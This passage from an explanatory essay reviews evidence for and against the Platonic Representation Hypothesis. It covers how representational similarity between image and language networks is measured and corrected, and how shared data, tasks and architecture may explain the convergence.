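where P(a,b) is how often the two occur together. If each occurs 10% of the time and both occur together 5% of the time, instead of the 1% expected by chance, the first term is log 5. If every event in the world has exactly one image and exactly one description, these numbers are the same for images and text, so both kinds of network end up with the same similarities.

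Even in this ideal case, the networks converge on representing how often things occur together, the third candidate. These statistics often reflect natural properties, but they also change when the mix of events changes, as when storms make brine common. Real images and text also lack the one-to-one match. For example, Huh and colleagues note that no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

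### Measuring whether networks agree

The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing which inputs different networks represent as similar. For each input, researchers list the few other inputs that a network represents most similarly, then calculate what share of that list also appears on another network's list. Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 image networks, those that performed well on more tasks agreed more with one another. They also compared language models with image networks on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Better language models agreed more with the image networks, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

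Scores like these need a baseline, because unrelated signals can score above zero. Suppose one frog sorts the eight pools into low and high salinity, another sorts them into good and bad, and neither frog's signal gives any information about the other's. For each frog, every pool has three neighbors that share its signal. The two frogs' lists of neighbors always have one pool in common, for a score of one third. Two random lists of three would score 3/7 on average.

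*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that chance similarity can make large networks look more alike than they are. Measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities among inputs give even unrelated networks positive scores, and these scores rise with the width of the layers. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two networks with 30 layers each, that is the highest of 900 scores.

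Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, repeating the analysis many times, and counting only agreement above nearly all of the shuffled results. On the most common overall measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the measure of shared neighbors, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks' representations are becoming more alike in which inputs are close to each other, but not in how far apart the inputs are, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

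Later work disputes how to interpret that contrast. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend from the overall measure. They leave open whether the whole pattern converges.

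*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questioned the evidence from neighbors. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two networks may pick the same neighbor because nothing more similar is available. If the collection has many cars, though, an image network may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. For one pair of networks, the overlap between lists of ten neighbors fell from 0.135 with 1,024 examples to 0.008 with 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance, but pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62.

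When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of examples as neighbors, the overlap stayed stable regardless of the number of examples. Image and language networks therefore share broad categories but arrange the members differently. This fits Shani and colleagues' finding that language models match human categories better than they match human judgments of typicality. More detailed captions improved the agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so information missing from the captions doesn't fully explain the difference. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models on reasoning and knowledge, and the newer ones did not continue the earlier trend toward closer agreement with image networks.

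### Agreement from shared data, tasks and designs

Models can learn similar representations simply because they are trained on the same tasks. Shared training data can have the same effect, just as two frogs on the same stretch of coast might both learn to look for green algae.

Developers train many large models on similar text and images from the web, and most language models learn by predicting the next token, so these models often overlap in both data and task. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested the effects of both kinds of overlap across a broad set of experiments. Models had more similar representations when their datasets or tasks overlapped, and the effect was strongest when both did.

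Shared training data can't explain every case in which networks learn similar representations. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi with two image networks, one trained to recognize objects and the other to recognize places. Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one network to the later layers of the other with a simple learned connection, and the combination still worked well, even though the networks had learned from different collections of photographs. The similarity could come from the structure of the visible world, but both networks also had similar designs and learned to name things that people had chosen to photograph. Their early layers were more interchangeable than their later ones, as we would expect if the networks mostly shared representations of edges and textures.

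A network's design can produce similarity without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems, using an overall measure of similarity. Untrained models scored 0.864 with one another, and trained models scored 0.612. Because untrained models have learned nothing, their similarity must come from their design, the test problems or the measure. The measure probably contributes, because Usama and Chang did not apply Gröger and colleagues' correction.

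They also found that trained models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If the models were similar because they represented reality accurately, we would expect the opposite. Math problems did show the opposite pattern, perhaps because there are fewer ways to solve them correctly. A probe trained on one model predicted with 66% accuracy whether another model's answer was right, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been 63% accurate. Removing the information that the probe used changed at most 5.5% of answers, so the models barely used this shared information.

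The choice of test inputs also affects how similar networks' representations appear. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that networks converge as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what they converge to. It argues that the networks alone are unlikely to explain their similarity, because a representation depends on both the network and the data used for the comparison.

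*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) proposes a more modest version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on the statistics of the process that generates their data. It argues that researchers would need to study how models use their representations in tasks to show that they represent anything beyond those statistics. A stronger test of convergence would also compare networks with different designs, trained on separate data for different tasks.
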